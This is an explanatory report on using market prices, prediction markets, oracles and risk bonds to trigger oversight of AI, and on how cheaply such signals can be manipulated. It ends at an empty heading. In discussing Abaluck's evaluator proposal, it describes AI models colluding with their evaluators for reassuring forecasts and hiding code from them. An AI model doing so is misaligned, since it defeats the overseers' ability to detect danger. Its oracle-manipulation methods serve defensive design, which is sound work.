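# Market signals as triggers for AI oversight, and how far well-funded AI agents could move them

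## How a market price comes to control a decision

A market trigger is a rule that starts, stops or permits an action when a market price, or a figure computed from prices, crosses a set level. Stock exchanges already halt trading when an index falls far enough, crypto lending programs sell a borrower's collateral when its price drops, and a few online organisations adopt or reject proposals according to which of two prices is higher. Several writers want to use such rules to oversee artificial intelligence, so that a worsening forecast or a jump in bond yields would set off an inspection or a pause. Whether that would work depends a good deal on how hard the signal is to move, and AI agents with large sums of money could one day be among the traders who might want to move it.

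### How trades set a price

Most stock exchanges, and the large crypto exchanges, keep an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which takes the best offer on the other side, then the next best, until the trader has the whole amount (*A Theory for Market Impact*, 2008). Suppose sellers are offering 50 shares at $10.00, another 50 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.10. An order for 100 shares uses up the two cheapest offers, and the lowest price at which anyone will now sell is $10.10. The buyer has spent about $1,000 and raised the asking price by 1%. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $10.00, the same order would not have moved the price. Traders use "depth" to mean how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount. Orders of the same size use up the same offers whether or not the buyer has inside knowledge.

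An automated market maker does without the list. It is a program that holds reserves of two assets and sets their price by formula as people trade against it. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020), in *Uniswap v2 Core*, describe the version that the crypto exchange Uniswap adopted. If the reserves are x and y, no trade may reduce their product:

x · y = k

The spot price, which is the asset's current price, is the dollar reserve divided by the token reserve. In a pool with 100 tokens and $10,000, a token costs $100 and k is 1,000,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in $1,000 raises the dollar reserve to $11,000. The token reserve must then fall to 1,000,000 / 11,000, or about 90.9, so the trader receives about 9.1 tokens and the new spot price is $121. In a pool ten times the size, the same $1,000 would raise the price to only about $102. In general, adding a fraction f to the dollar reserve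 multiplies the price by (1 + f)², so the market's depth is determined by the size of its reserves.

The $1,000 in this example is capital, and the buyer doesn't lose most of it because the buyer now holds tokens. The size of the loss depends on how other traders respond. If they still think a token is worth $100, they will start selling into the pool at $121 and continue until the price is back near $100. This is countertrading, which means trading against a price one thinks is wrong and so pushing it back. Here it leaves the buyer with tokens worth $909, a loss of about $91. If nobody else noticed the price change, the buyer could sell the tokens back to the pool and lose only Uniswap's 0.3% fee on each trade, about $6 in total. The cost of attack is what a manipulator expects to lose by moving a signal far enough for long enough, and it can be a small fraction of the capital required.

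### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out, usually $1, if a stated event happens. If a contract trades at 70 cents, someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain ten cents by buying, and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance expects to gain ten cents by selling. Their trades settle on a price between their estimates, and observers read 70 cents as a probability of 70%. This reading is approximate because fees and having to tie up money for months keep people from correcting small errors, and because a trader with a lot of money influences the price more than one with little, regardless of which of them knows more.

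Somebody also has to judge what happened in the world, for instance who won an election. This judgement is called resolution. Settlement, the moment and the rule that fix a contract's payout, depends on it. Resolution and settlement may not happen at the same time as the event. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), which documents data from the prediction market Polymarket, lists a market's end date separately from the time the contract settles. An automatic payout needs an oracle, the mechanism that supplies an outside fact, such as a price or an election result, to an automated system.

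For most of their history, prediction markets covered events that traders could not easily influence. The fastest-growing contracts today are bets on asset prices, which traders can move by trading the asset.

### One signal, from trade to payout

Polymarket opens a new contract every five minutes on whether Bitcoin's price will end the five minutes at or above where it started. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes the path from a trade to a payout, along which no person exercises any judgement. People set Bitcoin's spot price by trading it on exchanges such as Binance. Several data firms each average the price across the exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Each independent operator in Chainlink, the network that serves as the contract's oracle, takes the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of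 the operators' results. Since 14 August 2026, the contract has used the average of this published price over 60 seconds. A program compares the average at the close with the one at the open and pays $1 to whoever holds the winning side.

These medians protect the contract against a faulty feed or a single rogue exchange, but less well against someone trading heavily on the largest exchange. Other traders profit from closing price gaps between exchanges, so they spread the move to the rest within seconds. Dai and colleagues find that Binance's price and the oracle's are usually about 0.025% apart.

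The averaging step deals with a different weakness, the brief push. A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, is the average of a price over a set window. Uniswap's program computes one by keeping a running total, to which it adds the current price for every second that passes. Anyone who wants the average between two moments takes the total at each and divides the difference by the seconds elapsed:

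average = (total at end − total at start) / (seconds between)

If a price stands at $100 for 50 seconds and someone then drives it to $106 for the last ten, the 60-second average is $101, a sixth of the full $6 increase. A longer window would shrink the effect of that push further, but it would also make the average slower to reflect real news.

Replace the $1 payout at the end of this path with some other action, and the result is a trigger of the general kind.

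### Three triggers in use

*Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022) explains that crypto lending protocols, which are programs that lend against collateral, use an oracle to value that collateral. They liquidate a loan by selling the collateral to repay it, and aim to do so before the collateral is worth less than the debt. At the time, most protocols that used a time-weighted average price (TWAP) averaged over 30 minutes. Suppose someone borrows $100 against tokens worth $150, and the program liquidates the loan if the average values the tokens below $120. The token's price then drops 30% in one step and stays there. The collateral is now worth $105, but a minute later the 30-minute average has fallen by only 1%. With a simple average, the program takes 20 minutes to act, and a further 5% drop in that time would leave the collateral worth less than the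 debt.

Stock exchanges cannot wait that long. Under rules in force since 2013, US exchanges stop all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, provided that this happens before 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rule uses the index as it stands, with no averaging and no inquiry into why it fell. It fired four times in March 2020. (What traders do when they see a halt coming is a separate problem, which belongs with the objections to acting on prices at all.)

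The third case comes closest to what people have in mind for AI, because the price decides a question of policy. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which citizens vote on the goal and decision markets choose the policies that serve it. In a decision market, people trade on what would happen under each option, and the prices are used to choose between the options. LessWrong's entry on the subject gives the example of a company that will open a store in either Arcadia or Boston and lets employees trade contracts on the revenue of each store. If Arcadia trades at 80 and Boston at 120, the company picks Boston and reverses every trade in the Arcadia contract. Traders in Arcadia contracts therefore only have to think about what would happen if the Arcadia store opened.

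MetaDAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), does this with real money. A DAO holds its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain. In *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) likens most DAOs to public companies, with members voting on proposals as shareholders do. At MetaDAO and the other organisations that use its system, members trade instead of voting, and the goal is the price of the organisation's own token. Reith and Slusallek (2024) describe the mechanics in *Security Peer Review*, an audit of the programs.

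Each proposal carries an instruction that the program can execute, such as a payment to a developer. It opens two markets, one for the case that the proposal passes and one for the case that it fails. A trader who deposits one META, the organisation's token, receives one "pass META" and one "fail META", and a deposit of dollar tokens splits into pass dollars and fail dollars. Pass META trades only against pass dollars, and fail META only against fail dollars. When the proposal is decided, the winning tokens convert back into META or dollar tokens, and the losing ones become worthless. This cancels the trades in the losing market. If a trader spends pass dollars and the proposal fails, they still hold the matching fail dollars and get the whole deposit back. Early versions ran the two markets on an order book, but too few people posted offers, so MetaDAO switched to automated market makers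 that use the constant-product formula.

In an example from Delphi Digital, a research firm, META trades at $1,000 on the open market, at $1,100 in the pass market and at $900 in the fail market. Traders evidently think the proposal would make the token more valuable. Trading lasts three days, and the proposal passes if the pass market's TWAP ends at least 3% above the fail market's.

Real margins can be much thinner than in that example. In June 2026 a proposal to buy out the holders of ZKFG, a token linked to a crypto project called Zinc, passed after $647,450 of trading. Solana Compass (2026) gives closing prices of $0.1614 in the pass market and $0.1545 in the fail market, a gap of about 4.5%, though the rule uses average prices, which may have differed. A trigger can also work correctly and have no effect. An earlier version of the buyout had passed too, but nobody could carry it out,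 partly because the instructions attached to it were invalid.

### Four points of failure

The failure most people think of is that someone may move the price, and the five-minute Bitcoin contract is a clear example. Until August 2026 it settled on a single reading of the oracle, and large Bitcoin orders began to arrive on Binance in the last ten seconds before settlement. Dai and colleagues found that when such orders pushed the price against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% normally.

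Someone may instead corrupt the fact behind the price. A contract on whether a company will report a safety incident this year depends on what the company chooses to report and on whoever judges whether the report counts. Traders who foresee a cover-up will price the contract low. Averaging the price or deepening the market does not help, because the price accurately forecasts a corrupted outcome. The two failures can overlap, as they did with the Bitcoin contract, where traders moved the price of Bitcoin, which was the fact the contract depended on.

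Sentiment signals measure opinion through posts, news, comments or surveys, so fake opinions can distort them. Posting a fake comment costs almost nothing, whereas trading on a false opinion loses money, and nobody profits from correcting a fake comment the way a trader profits from correcting a wrong price. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. Fake opinions can also affect market prices if traders believe them.

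Even when nobody manipulates the price, a badly built rule can turn it into the wrong action. Reith and Slusallek noticed that MetaDAO's averages kept running after a proposal's trading period had ended, so a late price move could in theory reverse the result if nobody finalised it promptly. They rated the problem as low in severity, and MetaDAO accepted the risk. A more ordinary defect, according to Delphi Digital, is that the average gives the first day as much weight as the last, although most people only start trading towards the end. Two prices will also differ a little by chance, and a fixed margin of 3% is a crude way to allow for this. Hanson, in *Futarchy Details*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, would rather fit a statistical model to both prices and approve a proposal only if the model shows that the gap is unlikely enough to be due to chance.

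### False alarms and missed alarms

Each of the four failures leads to either a false alarm, in which the trigger fires without cause, or a missed alarm, in which it does not fire when it should. The loan that stayed open for 20 minutes on collateral worth $105 was a missed alarm. A shorter window or a threshold above $120 would have caught it sooner, but would also have liquidated some sound loans during brief dips.

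An interested party may want a missed alarm or a false one. A borrower close to liquidation wants the alarm missed, while someone hoping to buy the collateral cheaply would welcome a false one. If a trigger paused AI development, a developer facing the pause would gain from a missed alarm, and a competitor might gain from a false one. When the rule acts on a single reading, a false alarm is easier to cause, because one short push past the level is enough. Causing a missed alarm requires holding the signal down at every reading, against anyone who trades on the truth, for as long as the danger lasts. Averaging the readings narrows this difference because a short push is no longer enough. False alarms can also lead to a missed one later if the people in charge get tired of them and loosen the rule or switch the trigger off.

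## The case for letting prices trigger oversight of AI

The first argument for this kind of trigger is that a forecast can rise before any test finds anything. Many proposals for regulating AI tie safeguards to capabilities that a model has already shown, for instance in red teaming, where testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) objects that such capabilities "may be poor proxies for danger". They may also appear only after a model has become dangerous in a way nobody was measuring. Abaluck doesn't think companies can be left to act on a rising forecast themselves, because they would bear only part of the cost of a disaster.

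Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, argue for using prices as forecasts because no single expert is likely to know everything relevant to an uncertain event, and trading combines what different people know. People with valuable information tend to make bigger bets, so they influence the price most. A panel of experts has no obvious way to weight its members' views except by asking how confident they are. In a market on AI risks, an engineer who has watched a safety test fail and a biologist who knows which laboratory steps are hard could each trade on what they know, and the price would change within minutes, without the two ever meeting or writing a report.

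Hahn and Tetlock's best evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa where people bet modest sums on elections. Over four elections, its prices predicted better than the polls more than 75% of the time. But elections suit markets unusually well because they attract many traders and produce a clear result on a known date.

Such a market also costs the public little, because the losing traders pay the winners. Hahn and Tetlock add that even a very imperfect market can be worth having if it improves on what officials use now. This may be the strongest point in its favour, since the tests regulators have now may come too late.

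### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

The US government came close to running a market of this kind in 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, where people would trade contracts about the Middle East. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes contracts on indices of economic health, civil stability and military disposition, and possibly on specific events, such as whether US forces would leave a certain country within two years. DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the project.

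The market's website also gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as examples. On 28 July 2003, three days before traders could start to register, two senators publicly attacked the plan. Most of their objections in the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), were moral or about waste. But Wyden also pointed out that anybody could trade under a user name, and asked what would stop terrorists from betting to mislead the authorities about their plans or to make money from an attack. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation of a market with few participants could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm", which would mean a missed alarm or a false one if the market were used as a trigger.

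According to CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003), the Pentagon agreed to drop the programme the day after the news conference. Nobody ever traded on it, so the episode doesn't show whether other traders would have corrected a terrorist's bets. Hahn and Tetlock also worry that terrorists could learn about the government's security plans from the same prices that officials use to learn about attack plans. A public price that triggered AI inspections would have a similar drawback, because a developer could see how close it was to being inspected.

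### Why a manipulator might make a price more accurate

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, and Ryan Oprea responded to the fear of manipulation by arguing that the presence of people who want to distort a price can make it more accurate.

Suppose a government will inspect an AI developer if the price of a contract that pays $1 in the event of a serious accident this year rises above 20 cents, and well-informed traders put the chance of an accident at 30%. To avoid the inspection, the developer sells contracts until the price falls to 15 cents. Each contract will pay out 30 cents on average, so anyone who buys one at that price expects to gain 15 cents at the developer's expense. If traders buy a million of them, the developer expects to lose $150,000. The prospect of such gains gives more people a reason to study the developer and bring money to the market, and their buying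 pushes the price back up.

The argument holds even if losing money does not deter manipulators. A manipulator who does not care about losses is the most profitable person to trade against, which is why the blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* describes the effect as a subsidy to informed traders.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, formalize this by extending the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the price and the target. The other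 traders don't know the target.

In this model, the average target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects a developer to want a low price, they attribute some of the selling to that motive and lower the price less. Only the manipulation they fail to predict affects the price, and it acts like noise because it is unrelated to the truth. Greater uncertainty about the target therefore adds noise, which Hanson and Oprea find can raise the average accuracy of the price.

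Kyle's basic model, with the manipulation treated simply as noise, shows how. Let σ_v measure how uncertain people are about the asset's value before trading starts, and σ_u how much the noise traders' orders vary (both are standard deviations). If N informed traders all know the value, each can expect to earn

profit per informed trader = σ_u · σ_v / ((N + 1) · √N)

and the share of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, that remains after trading is

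share remaining = 1 / (N + 1)

The noise, σ_u, appears only in the profit formula. With a fixed number of informed traders, doubling the noise doesn't change the price's accuracy, because the traders can hide larger orders among the noise and so trade twice as much. Their profits also double. If σ_u · σ_v is $12,000 and it costs $5,000 to find out what the asset is worth, one informed trader earns $6,000, which covers the research. A second would reduce the earnings to about $2,800 each, so only one takes part and half the original uncertainty remains. If the noise doubles, two traders can earn about $5,700 each, so the second joins and only a third of the original uncertainty remains.

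This accuracy is an average over everything the manipulator might have wanted. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a particular trade can still move the price the wrong way if other people think the trader may know something and underestimate how much the trader wants to move it. Better average accuracy would help a government that consults a hundred prices a year, but it is much less reassuring when one price in one week can trigger a pause on a company.

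Hanson also concedes that the theory "isn't an absolute guarantee", since it assumes, among other things, that traders betting against a manipulator have enough money. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), which gives an early version of the theory, assumes that these traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain and not about how much they might lose. Real traders limit their bets, especially against someone richer. The contract also has to pay out, so nobody has a reason to buy a bet on a catastrophe that would destroy the exchange. Hanson says that laboratory experiments support the theory, although a later experiment found that well-funded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the price.

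For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that enough traders know something about the truth. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with facts that no research could uncover would convince other traders that he wasn't a manipulator. Hahn and Tetlock warn that prices may help little when only one or two people hold the relevant information. The evidence that a new model is dangerous may exist only inside the company that built it, which is also the most likely to want the price kept low.

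### Forecasters with inside access

Abaluck's proposal is largely a response to this problem of hidden knowledge. A government agency or an outside contractor would run a set of AI models called evaluators. Every leading developer would have to give them read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. A rule fixed in advance would combine the estimates for different dangers into one number, for instance by taking the highest. If that number crossed a threshold, the regulator would intervene. Abaluck thinks the most natural intervention is to pause development while human auditors investigate.

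The forecasts need to be worded as precisely as prediction-market contracts. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, generally available before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

This conditional forecast also gives the regulator a rule for lifting a pause. During a pause, the current risk may be low only because the developer has stopped work. A rule based on current risk could restart development at once, then pause it again when the risk returned. Abaluck would have the evaluators forecast the risk if work resumed, and would lift the pause once that forecast had fallen for a fixed period. Like averaging a price, the waiting period prevents one unusually low reading from triggering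 a decision.

Abaluck leaves the threshold mostly open, saying it needs separate analysis. A chance of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, but even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. The forecasts would also be more useful for deciding whether to act than for deciding what to do. A regulator choosing between remedies would need to estimate how each would change the risk, and Abaluck expects those estimates to depend heavily on the details of the remedy.

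This trigger can work without anyone trading, since market prices are just one input to the evaluators' forecasts. Some prices would come from public exchanges, and others might come from markets inside the companies, where employees would have to trade with money given to them for that purpose. Abaluck sees models as having an advantage over public markets because they can update their forecasts frequently and cover more kinds of events, whereas a market needs enough money in each contract.

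Under this arrangement, moving a market price would affect the trigger only to the extent that the evaluators relied on that price. But a manipulator could mislead an evaluator without making a losing trade, and nobody earns money by correcting the evaluator's forecast. Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore applies only to the market input, and the rest of the system needs other defences.

Abaluck's main concern here is collusion. An advanced model under evaluation might offer an evaluator something in return for a reassuring forecast. To make this harder, Abaluck would use several evaluators of different origins and keep developers from learning which ones they were. Any communication the regulator detected between an evaluator and the model it was judging would trigger an alert and a harsh intervention. Different origins help only if the evaluators don't share the same weakness, which they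 might if they were trained on similar data with similar methods.

The evaluators would also run on secure machines with no outgoing network connection, and release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Abaluck proposes this mainly to protect trade secrets, since a Claude model that inspected OpenAI's code might otherwise pass it on to Anthropic. The restrictions would also leave fewer channels for a bargain.

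This only works if the evaluators see the evidence. Abaluck suggests regular audits to check that their information is complete, with large fines and criminal liability for people who hide information. The models might also hide code, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. The evaluators would have to allow for it in their forecasts, which would take a lot of judgement. In June 2026 Abaluck still rated the best human forecasters above AI models, and wanted people to test the evaluators first on frequent events such as release dates and benchmark scores. Success on these tests would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the evaluators can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

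### Paying for markets that don't yet exist

Most of the public prices that Abaluck wants to give the evaluators don't exist. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, want AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists to fund markets that would produce them. The contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, as well as what AI systems will be able to do.

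They give two reasons why such markets haven't appeared on their own. Few firms have yet wanted to insure themselves against AI's effects on jobs, and speculators dislike tying up money for years. The second problem also distorts the price. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, someone who is certain that a contract will pay $1 in five years should offer at most 1 / 1.04⁵ dollars, or about 82 cents. That ceiling rises as the payout approaches, but a trigger set at 85 cents would not fire for about the first ten months, even if every trader were sure of the outcome from the start.

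A market with few traders has erratic prices and a wide gap between offers to buy and offers to sell, which keep other traders away. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that a sponsor could draw them in by staking money on both sides of a contract, or by paying people to post offers close to the current price. The sponsor would pay for the market's depth, while the traders who set the price would still risk their own money. Nobody knows how much sponsorship this would take. AI companies would be awkward sponsors if the price is to trigger oversight of them, because a company that disliked the signal could stop paying for the depth that protects it.

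In their own test for manipulation, Fradkin and colleagues argue that a few million dollars might distort the sales of one product or the headcount of a small firm, but not the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for a major occupation. Using those figures protects the outcome on which the contract settles. The contract's price is less protected, and a trigger would act on that price long before settlement.

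Fradkin and colleagues also want contracts to rest on data that somebody will keep publishing in the same form, which rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. Many of the contracts a safety regulator would most like to see, such as one on whether a given developer will report a serious incident, fail that test unless the law requires the report. Contracts on national employment pass easily but would provide little information about whether a particular model is dangerous. This matters less to Fradkin and colleagues, who want to inform students, firms and governments and do not propose a rule triggered by the price.

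### Bonds that lose money when AI does harm

Bonds might attract larger investors because they pay a regular income. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral, and the insurer pays them a high rate of interest. If a disaster specified in the bond's terms happens, the insurer uses some or all of the collateral to pay claims, and the investors lose that money.

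AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue bonds of this kind. The coupon would cover the investors' expected annual loss plus a multiple of that loss as a reward for taking the risk:

coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, developers would pay between 10% and 14% of the cover each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million in cover. Independent assessors would also rate each developer on a safety index, and developers with worse ratings would pay more.

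A separate proposal, for AI risk bonds, centres on the yield as a price for danger. Suppose investors care only about their average return, and a bond pays nothing at all if an AI system causes a defined harm. Let q be the chance of that harm, r what a dollar in a safe asset grows to, and R what a dollar in the bond grows to if nothing goes wrong. Investors will be indifferent between the two when

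(1 − q) · R = r, and therefore q = 1 − r / R

If safe assets earn 4%, a 2% chance of the harm gives a yield of about 6.1%, and a 5% chance gives about 9.5%. An observer could calculate the probability from the yield.

In practice, the yield would be much harder to interpret. Investors in the proposal's own model dislike risk and demand a higher yield than this formula gives, so anyone who applied the formula would overestimate the danger. The catastrophe bond has the same problem. A coupon of 14% could mean an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of six, or 2.8% with a multiple of four. The yields on two developers' bonds might not be comparable either, because under the risk-bond proposal each developer defines the harm its bond covers.

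One hopeful result of the model behind the risk bonds is that a developer can usually lower its yield by disclosing more. Investors lose money only if things go badly enough, so anything that makes very bad outcomes seem less likely reassures them, even if their view of the average outcome stays the same. But the model assumes that no issuer or investor is big enough to manipulate the price, and someone designing a trigger cannot assume that. Investors would also be expected to rely on ratings from accredited auditors rather than judge AI systems themselves, so the yield might reflect little beyond the auditors' opinion, and it would be simpler to ask the auditors directly.

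AI Frontiers' article treats even a failed bond sale as useful, since it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But the sale might also fail because investors found the risk too hard to judge. Some would be put off because a disaster bad enough to wipe out the bond would probably hit their technology shares too.

Under both proposals, the event defined in the bond releases money but does not start an inspection. The pressure on developers would come from what they pay investors. AI Frontiers' article also suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a developer's licence. A developer that could not sell its bonds would then be unable to operate, so the bond market would in effect act as a trigger for oversight.

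### What has actually run

Both kinds of bond, Abaluck's tripwire, and the sponsored markets that Fradkin and colleagues describe are still proposals. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament on how AI will affect jobs, but it rewards accurate forecasts from a $35,000 prize pool and involves no trading. No AI system is publicly known to be under oversight that a market price can trigger.

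The closest case in AI safety concerns the choice of research projects. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) announced markets to help the startup select projects for the fourth round of MARS, a training programme in Cambridge for people entering the field. The markets ran on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. Geodesic put forward nine proposals in three groups, and traders predicted whether each project, if chosen, would produce results such as a paper or a post on the forum LessWrong with at least 50 upvotes. Geodesic planned to average the forecasts for each project and choose the one with the best average in each group. It would cancel the trades on the others, much as MetaDAO does with its losing market.

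Geodesic believed its markets were the first public use of futarchy to choose concrete research projects. Because they used play money to choose among student projects, a wealthy outsider had little reason to interfere. The results used to settle the markets could still be distorted, and one reader worried that if the practice spread, people would start to chase upvotes on LessWrong. Geodesic replied that anyone who had bet on a low score would have the opposite incentive, and that it would cancel a market if someone had obviously manipulated the result.

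## The case that a price is only as safe as it is expensive to move

The people who supply price feeds to crypto lending programs have a lot of practice protecting prices that trigger automatic actions. They assume that anyone with enough money can move any price. UMA, whose oracle settled Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election, tells developers that any oracle on a blockchain "can be corrupted — for a price". A blockchain has no courts to punish manipulators, so UMA tries to make corruption unprofitable. Wonderland (2024), promoting its own oracle design in *Oracle Manipulation 101*, likewise expects manipulation wherever the profit exceeds the cost. A government that used a price to oversee AI could also deter manipulators with fines and prison sentences, as long as it could work out who had traded.

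### Cost against gain

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, express the condition for a safe price as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation, it is

C(r, τ) > B(r, τ)

Here r is the factor by which the price is wrong, so r = 1.2 means 20% too high, and τ is how long it stays wrong. C, the cost of attack, is the least a manipulator would have to lose to keep the price wrong by that factor for that long. B is the most anyone could gain from the error, for instance by borrowing against collateral that a lending program overvalues. Müller and colleagues want C to be much larger than B, to leave a margin of safety.

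If the price is used only for a trigger, B is zero until the price reaches the threshold, and then B jumps. For example, someone hoping to liquidate a loan for a bonus can earn nothing until the program classifies the loan as unsound, when the whole bonus becomes available. The relevant cost is therefore that of moving the price from its current level to the threshold, which changes whenever the price does.

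C counts only what the manipulator loses, not the capital needed for the attack. That capital is a separate barrier, which stops only people who can't raise it, even if the attack would be profitable. Studies of attacks often call both amounts the "cost", although the capital can be a thousand times the loss.

### What it takes to move a pool

For a constant-product pool, both amounts follow from the reserves. Müller and colleagues give these formulas for raising a token's price:

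capital = y · (√r − 1)

loss = y · (√r + 1/√r − 2)

The pool's dollar reserve before the trade is y, and r is the factor by which the manipulator raises the price. The formulas hold if the pool starts at the true price and charges no fee, and the trade doesn't change the true price. The loss is the amount the manipulator pays minus the tokens' value at the true price. In the $10,000 pool from the start of this report, a push from $100 to $121 makes r = 1.21, and the formulas give the same $1,000 of capital and $91 loss. Pushing the price down by the same factor causes the same loss.

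Doubling the reserves doubles both the capital required and the loss. Moving the price a small fraction ε away from its true value requires capital of about y · ε/2 and causes a loss of about y · ε²/4. Halving the distance from the true price to a threshold therefore halves the capital but cuts the loss to a quarter. This makes a trigger cheapest to manipulate when its signal is already close to the threshold, which is also when people are most likely to disagree about whether it should fire.

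The pattern reverses once the price passes three times its starting level. Beyond that point, each further step up adds less to the loss than the step before. This matters for average prices, because an extreme price may need to last only a moment to move the average, though few people would try to hold a price at ten times its true value for long.

If the same token trades in several pools, countertraders will buy it where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive. Müller and colleagues find that when this trading is instant and free, the pools behave like a single pool with their combined reserves. Splitting the same money among more pools then adds no protection.

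These results apply to a minority of the price feeds in use. Müller and colleagues note that most working oracles still collect prices from exchanges and other sources outside the blockchain, where no formula links depth to reserves. The results also leave out pools like those Uniswap introduced in version 3, which let depositors choose the range of prices at which their money is available. The inequality still applies in both cases, but using it requires estimating C from data.

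Fees raise the manipulator's loss. If the pool keeps a fraction φ of each payment, the manipulator must pay 1/(1 − φ) times as much to reach the same price. Even a 0.3% fee can matter, because it applies to the whole trade and the gain may be small in comparison. In an example from *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026), where the pool holds 10,000 units of collateral and 28 million dollar tokens, an attack of any size loses money at a 0.3% fee, even though the liquidation itself would still be profitable.

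A fee can also let a small distortion persist, as Müller and colleagues point out, because countertraders ignore a price gap smaller than the fee they would pay to close it. A designer who raises the fee to deter large pushes may therefore make small ones easier to sustain.

Borrowing can remove the capital barrier. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) separates the fixed cost of manipulating each price, mainly payments to get a transaction into the right place on the blockchain, from the variable cost, which rises with the size of the distortion. Flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction, can make the variable cost negligible. Nobody else can trade during that transaction, so if a program reads the spot price within it, other traders have no chance to correct the price first. Averaging the price over time is meant to fix this by requiring the wrong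 price to last long enough for other people to trade against it.

### Does a longer window cost proportionately more to move?

Uniswap's *Oracles*, a page for developers, says that the cost of manipulating a time-weighted average price (TWAP) rises roughly in line with the pool's liquidity and the length of the averaging window. The reasoning is that a manipulator who wants a one-hour average to be 5% too high must push the price up by 5% again in every block (a batch of transactions added to the blockchain at one time). Each time, the manipulator pays the pool's fee and loses money to traders who push the price back down.

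Angeris and Chitra (2020), in *Improved Price Oracles*, had already set out conditions under which traders profit by moving a pool's price to match a reference market. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has such a market because it trades on dozens of exchanges. A contract on whether an AI developer will have a serious accident may trade in only one place, and then anyone trading against a manipulator has to rely on their own estimate of the right price.

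Aspembitova and Erlich (2022), in *Attack Cost and Profit from Manipulating Constant Product Market Maker TWAP Oracles*, also found that the cost of manipulation rose in line with liquidity and window length. In one example, a manipulator tries to force the liquidation of a sound $100,000 position to collect a 5% bonus. The lending program values the debt using a 30-minute average price from a pool holding $200,000. The manipulator would lose about $214,000 moving that average far enough to gain $5,000. They also considered a borrower who inflates the value of the collateral. In their model, this was unprofitable for every distortion they tried once the pool held at least twice as much as the borrower's collateral.

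They chose the window length from trading records, because a wrong price counts until somebody trades again. In two weeks of data from December 2021, the main pool for ether and USDC, a token worth a dollar, usually updated its price quickly, but a few gaps between updates lasted more than 800 seconds, so they recommended a window of at least 20 minutes. A pool with less trading would need a longer window.

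Three months later, Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, challenged the belief that the cost of manipulation rises in proportion to the averaging window. They showed that, with the arithmetic averages used in Uniswap version 2, a brief, extreme distortion could cost less than a modest one sustained for the whole window, because arithmetic averages are sensitive to outliers. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022), an article based on their paper, gives an example: if 99 readings out of 100 are 1, a single reading of 101 doubles the average.

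The pool formula suggests why cost grows more slowly than the window length. For very large distortions, the loss grows roughly with the square root of r. If the window is four times as long, a single false reading must be about four times as extreme, but the loss only about doubles. Lengthening the window still helps, but by less than Uniswap's rule implies.

Aspembitova and Erlich's $214,000 figure already assumes one brief distortion, so this finding doesn't reduce it. Mackinga and colleagues' other, more damaging result is that a manipulator who colludes with someone able to produce two blocks in a row can move the average at a cost orders of magnitude lower than in previously known attacks.

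### Control over consecutive blocks

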